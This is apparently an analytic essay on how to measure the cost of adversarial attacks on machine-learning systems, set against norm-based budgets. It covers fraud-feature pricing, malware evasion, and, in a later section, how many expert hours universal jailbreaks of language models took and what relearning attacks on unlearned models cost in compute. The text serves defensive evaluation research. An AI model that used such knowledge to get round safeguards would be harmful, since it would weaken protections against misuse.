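The boxing match is the best counterexample to the view that the original input doesn't matter. An attacker streaming the match past a copyright filter has to start from a particular video and keep it watchable, which limits how much they can change it, but the changes can be visible. The viewers want the attack to succeed, so they will put up with cropping or a wide border. Cropping shifts almost every pixel, so a norm budget would exclude it. People have also evaded copyright filters by filming a television screen. Someone trying to get a compromising photograph past a social network's filter faces a similar limit, since the victim has to remain recognisable.

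For some goals, the easiest attack doesn't involve machine learning. Papers often justify studying small perturbations with the example of a stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Either takes less expertise than designing a subtle pattern and works from every angle. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind also knocks signs over.

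### What attackers seem to do

The little evidence there is about real attackers suggests that they use simple methods. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, its detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found decades-old tricks.

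Both searches could have missed sophisticated attacks. An incident reaches the database only if someone notices and reports it. The phishing sample contains only pages that made the detector unsure, so it excludes any page that fooled the detector completely. The researchers say they can't yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for systems that detect network intrusions, where outsiders normally can't see the model or query it. It argues that the most practical attacks on these systems are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model. But its source for what attackers do is the 2023 paper, so it adds no independent evidence.

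Lists of "real-world" attacks also need careful reading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews documented cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some of them, academics attacked a production system without malice. These cases show that the attack is possible, but not whether anyone would find it worth paying for.

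A 2021 phishing contest shows why the number of queries is a poor measure of what an attack costs. Teams had to get pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied on their own expertise. If a day of an expert's time costs more than a few hundred queries, the third-placed team's attack may well have been cheaper.

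Researchers rarely measure what an attack costs. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. The difficulty of querying a model also depends on the system around it. At Facebook, the first layers of the spam filter are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, so an attack that takes little effort against a model in a laboratory may take much more against the whole system.

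### Putting a price on each change

In the earliest work on evading classifiers, researchers looked for the evasion that cost the attacker least. The field largely switched to mathematical distances after the discovery of adversarial images in 2013. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, returned to cost for tabular data, such as loan applications, where each column has its own meaning. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether changing a phone from Android to iPhone is imperceptible, since a fraudster cares about the price of the change.

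Each feature i has a price for moving from its old value to its new one, and the prices add up. An attacker with a budget of ε can afford any record x′ for which

$$c(x,x')=\sum_i c_i(x_i,x_i')\le\varepsilon$$

An attacker who cares about profit has no fixed budget. If a successful attack on record x brings in a gain g(x), the attacker goes ahead when

$$g(x)-c(x,x')\ge\tau$$

where τ is the smallest acceptable profit. This amounts to a separate budget of g(x) − τ for every record. A fraudster would spend $20 to get a $2,000 payment through but not to get a $10 one through. The expected loss from being caught can go into the gain as well.

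As with jailbreaks, premise 1 isn't needed here. If a fraudulent transaction gets through, the fraudster has won.

A large change to a loan application can cost far less than a small one. Suppose an invented lender approves applications that score above zero, and an applicant starts at −2.5. The prices here are those Kireev and colleagues assume for a home-loan dataset. Three answers are coded as 0 or 1: whether the applicant gave an email address, the type of contract, and whether the application came in at a weekend. Changing any of them from 0 to 1 costs $0.10 and adds 1 to the score. The applicant's credit rating runs from 0 to 1, and each rise of 0.01 adds 0.12 to the score. The applicant can raise the rating by paying someone with a perfect rating to share credit, which costs $10,000 and moves the rating halfway from its current value to 1.

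| Evasion | L0 | L1 | L2 | Linf | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change all three answers | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 | $0.30 |
| Raise the rating from 0.5 to 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | $10,000 |

Both evasions succeed by raising the score to 0.5. The 30-cent evasion is larger in every norm. A tester who used an L2 radius of 1 would include the $10,000 evasion and miss the 30-cent one.

Rescaling the features wouldn't fully solve this, because the cost of a change depends on the starting value. Under the same assumptions, raising the rating from 0.9 to 0.95 also takes one payment of $10,000, although the rating moves only a fifth as far.

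Kireev and colleagues tested attacks on real datasets with prices of this kind. For card fraud, they assumed $0.10 to disguise the device, $0.20 for a new email domain and about $20 for a different type of payment card. With a budget of $10, the attack succeeded on 45.3% of transactions, averaged over three models. With $30, it succeeded on 56.6%. An attacker with $10 can't afford a different card and so can spend at most $0.30, which means a $1 budget would allow exactly the same attacks.

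The gain from an attack matters as much as its cost. On a dataset of Twitter bots, an attacker with $1,000 to spend on each account could disguise 80.2% of them. The figure fell to 21.6% when each disguise had to gain at least as much as it cost, with each follower valued at a dollar, so most of the successful attacks would have lost money.

Thinking about price also suggests a simple defence, which is to ignore any feature an attacker can pay to change. For the Twitter bots, removing all of those features lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%. Accuracy fell further for card fraud, from 75.5% to 68.5%, and for home loans, from 68.0% to 55.6%.

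Adversarial training can also use prices, but the result depends on training against the right attacker. An attacker with $1,000 to spend still made a high profit against a model trained against a $10 attacker. On the home-loan data, training against a fixed budget sometimes increased the profit of a profit-seeking attacker, who adjusted spending to the size of the loan. Part of that increase may come from the measure, which averages profit over successful attacks only, so blocking the less profitable attacks raises the average even if attackers earn less in total. Training against the profit-seeking attacker worked better and gave comparable protection against attackers with fixed budgets.

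All these prices are estimates, some from darknet markets and some chosen for illustration. Kireev and colleagues note that a defender doesn't need exact prices. If a model withstands every attack that costs up to $20 at the assumed prices, it will still do so if the true prices are higher. This protection can fail if any true price is lower than assumed.

### Malware that still has to run

With malware, the attacker is limited by having to keep the altered program working. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the numbers a classifier receives from the object an attacker has to build. Instead of a radius, they specify four things: which alterations the attacker can make, what the object must still do, whether it looks plausible to a person who inspects it, and whether it survives clean-up tools that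 don't use machine learning.

A classifier for Android apps might use thousands of yes-or-no features, such as whether the app asks for a certain permission. An attacker who adds real code to an app to turn on one feature usually turns on others too, so a single alteration to the app can be a large change to the classifier's input.

Pierazzi and colleagues built an automatic attack that adds parts of harmless apps to malicious ones, and tested it using a collection of about 170,000 apps. The targets were a well-known classifier and a hardened version of it, designed to make attackers change more features. Evading the hardened version did require more changes, with more than 50 features changed on average, but the attack succeeded against both classifiers on every app that the code-editing software could process without crashing. Altering an app took less than 100 seconds in most cases and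 never more than about 33 minutes.

The hardening therefore raised the L0 distance much more than it raised the attacker's effort. An earlier malware study had let attackers change at most 20 features, and under that limit the hardened classifier would have looked far safer than it was. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring effort with norms overestimates the defence's robustness.

Their running times, though, don't include the preparation for the attack. The attacker already had full knowledge of the classifier, and somebody had to write the software and collect the harmless code. This preparation takes a lot of effort for the first app but almost none for the thousandth.

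### Adding computing time to distance

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2023), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, kept the norm but added a charge for time. They define the budget that an attack consumes as

$$B=\|\delta\|_p+\theta\,T$$

where T is the computing time needed to produce the altered input and θ is the weight given to time. With θ = 0, this is the ordinary norm budget. They tried values up to 2.

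Suppose attack A makes a change of size 1.0 in 0.1 units of time, and attack B makes one of size 0.6 in 0.6 units. If an attack's effort is its size plus θ times its time, B takes less effort when θ = 0 (0.6 against 1.0), and A takes less when θ = 1 (1.1 against 1.2). The order reverses at θ = 0.8.

To see how much this matters in practice, they split eight known attacks into components, such as the error measure an attack follows and the rule it uses to take steps, and recombined them. This gave 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They ran the attacks on seven datasets covering images, malware, phishing and network intrusions. For each test, they drew the accuracy curve of an imaginary attack that matches the best of the 576 at every budget, and ranked the real attacks by how close their own curves came to it.

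No attack was best throughout, and an attack's rank under one norm was a poor guide to its rank under another. Rankings on CIFAR-10 didn't carry over to any other dataset. Adversarial training also changed the order, so that some of the strongest attacks on an ordinary model were among the weakest on an adversarially trained one. On MNIST, under L2 and with time ignored, the ten best attacks on the ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained model.

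The effect of counting computing time depended on the norm. On MNIST, the Linf rankings were almost the same at every θ. The L2 rankings changed gradually as time was given more weight, and the L0 rankings changed considerably as soon as time was given any weight. Ignoring computing time is therefore fairly harmless in some tests but misleading in others.

The weak point is θ, the exchange rate needed to add a distance to a time. Sheatsley and colleagues leave it to the threat model rather than deriving it from anyone's expenses. The distance term has the same problem as before, since a larger change doesn't necessarily cost an attacker anything. T depends on the hardware, so the same attack uses less of the budget on a faster computer.

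### Expert hours and rented processors

For language models, some testers now report how long an expert needs to break the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. In each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in this case about biological misuse. This took about 10 minutes for the first system and more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, for the second. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

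Hours are easier to interpret than a norm. If an expert costs an illustrative $100 an hour, the first jailbreak cost about $17 and the second about $700. The safeguards improved a great deal, but many people who might want to misuse a model could still afford $700, provided they can find someone with the skill.

The trend is also narrower than the 40-fold figure suggests, because that figure compares two systems on one of the most heavily defended topics. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies (2025) of the same institute, gives the time needed as 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The report covers models released up to October 2025, so the times it gives may not apply to the strongest models of 2026.

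Relearning attacks are easier to price because most of the work is computation. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. The relearning test in TRIAGE used a model with 8 billion weights and at most 128,000 tokens, so it took at most about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations. Suppose a rented processor manages 200 trillion operations a second and costs $3 an hour, again in round figures.

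| Relearning attack | Operations | Processor time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIAGE, about 63 steps | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 31 seconds | 3 cents |
| Longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, 10,000 steps | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 17 hours | $52 |

The actual cost would be somewhat higher, since the processor also has to load the model and an attacker will probably need several runs to find good settings. Even so, the longer attack costs about as much as a restaurant meal for two, so neither step count would do much to stop an attacker who can spend $100. Finding suitable training text and knowing how to use it are likely to cost more than the processor, and the step count includes neither.

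### What a price leaves out

The effort an attack takes depends on the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a similar jailbreak. A measurement in expert hours may therefore overstate the danger from beginners and understate the danger from a specialist who knows a better method.

Prices also collapse when someone publishes an attack. The 10-minute jailbreak relied on a weakness that was already public, while the 7-hour one required something new. Some of the 40-fold difference thus reflects what was publicly known at the time, as well as how strong the safeguards were. If finding an attack costs F, each use costs v and people use it n times, the average cost per use is

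$$\frac{F}{n}+v$$

If an attack has a fixed cost F of $700 and a cost v of $1 per use, using it once costs $701, but using it a thousand times costs an average of $1.70 per use. A developer can raise the cost again by fixing the weakness, but can't do this for open-weight models because the copies are already on other people's computers.

The hours or dollars an attack takes are also hard to reproduce. An expert who has broken one system knows more when starting on the next, so nobody can run quite the same test twice. A test that takes 7 hours also measures only what one team needed, and another attacker with a better idea might need 20 minutes.

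Defenders of norms can argue that a norm is stable because it ignores cost. The set of pictures within 8/255 of a photograph is the same now as it was in 2017, whatever has happened to processor prices or attackers' skill, so researchers can compare a new classifier with an old one. A certificate also holds inside its radius against an attacker with unlimited money, a guarantee that no measurement in dollars can offer.

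This is a good reason to keep norms for tracking progress, but it doesn't support premise 3. The 30-cent loan application would stay outside an L2 radius of 1 no matter how long researchers kept using that radius.

Cost measures can gain some of this stability if testers state their assumptions. A defender who trains against attacks costing up to $20 can record the assumed price of changing each feature, leave a margin and check the prices again later. If a payment card that used to cost $20 now sells for $5, the defender can tell which claim no longer holds. A radius doesn't include prices, so the defender couldn't learn this from the radius alone.
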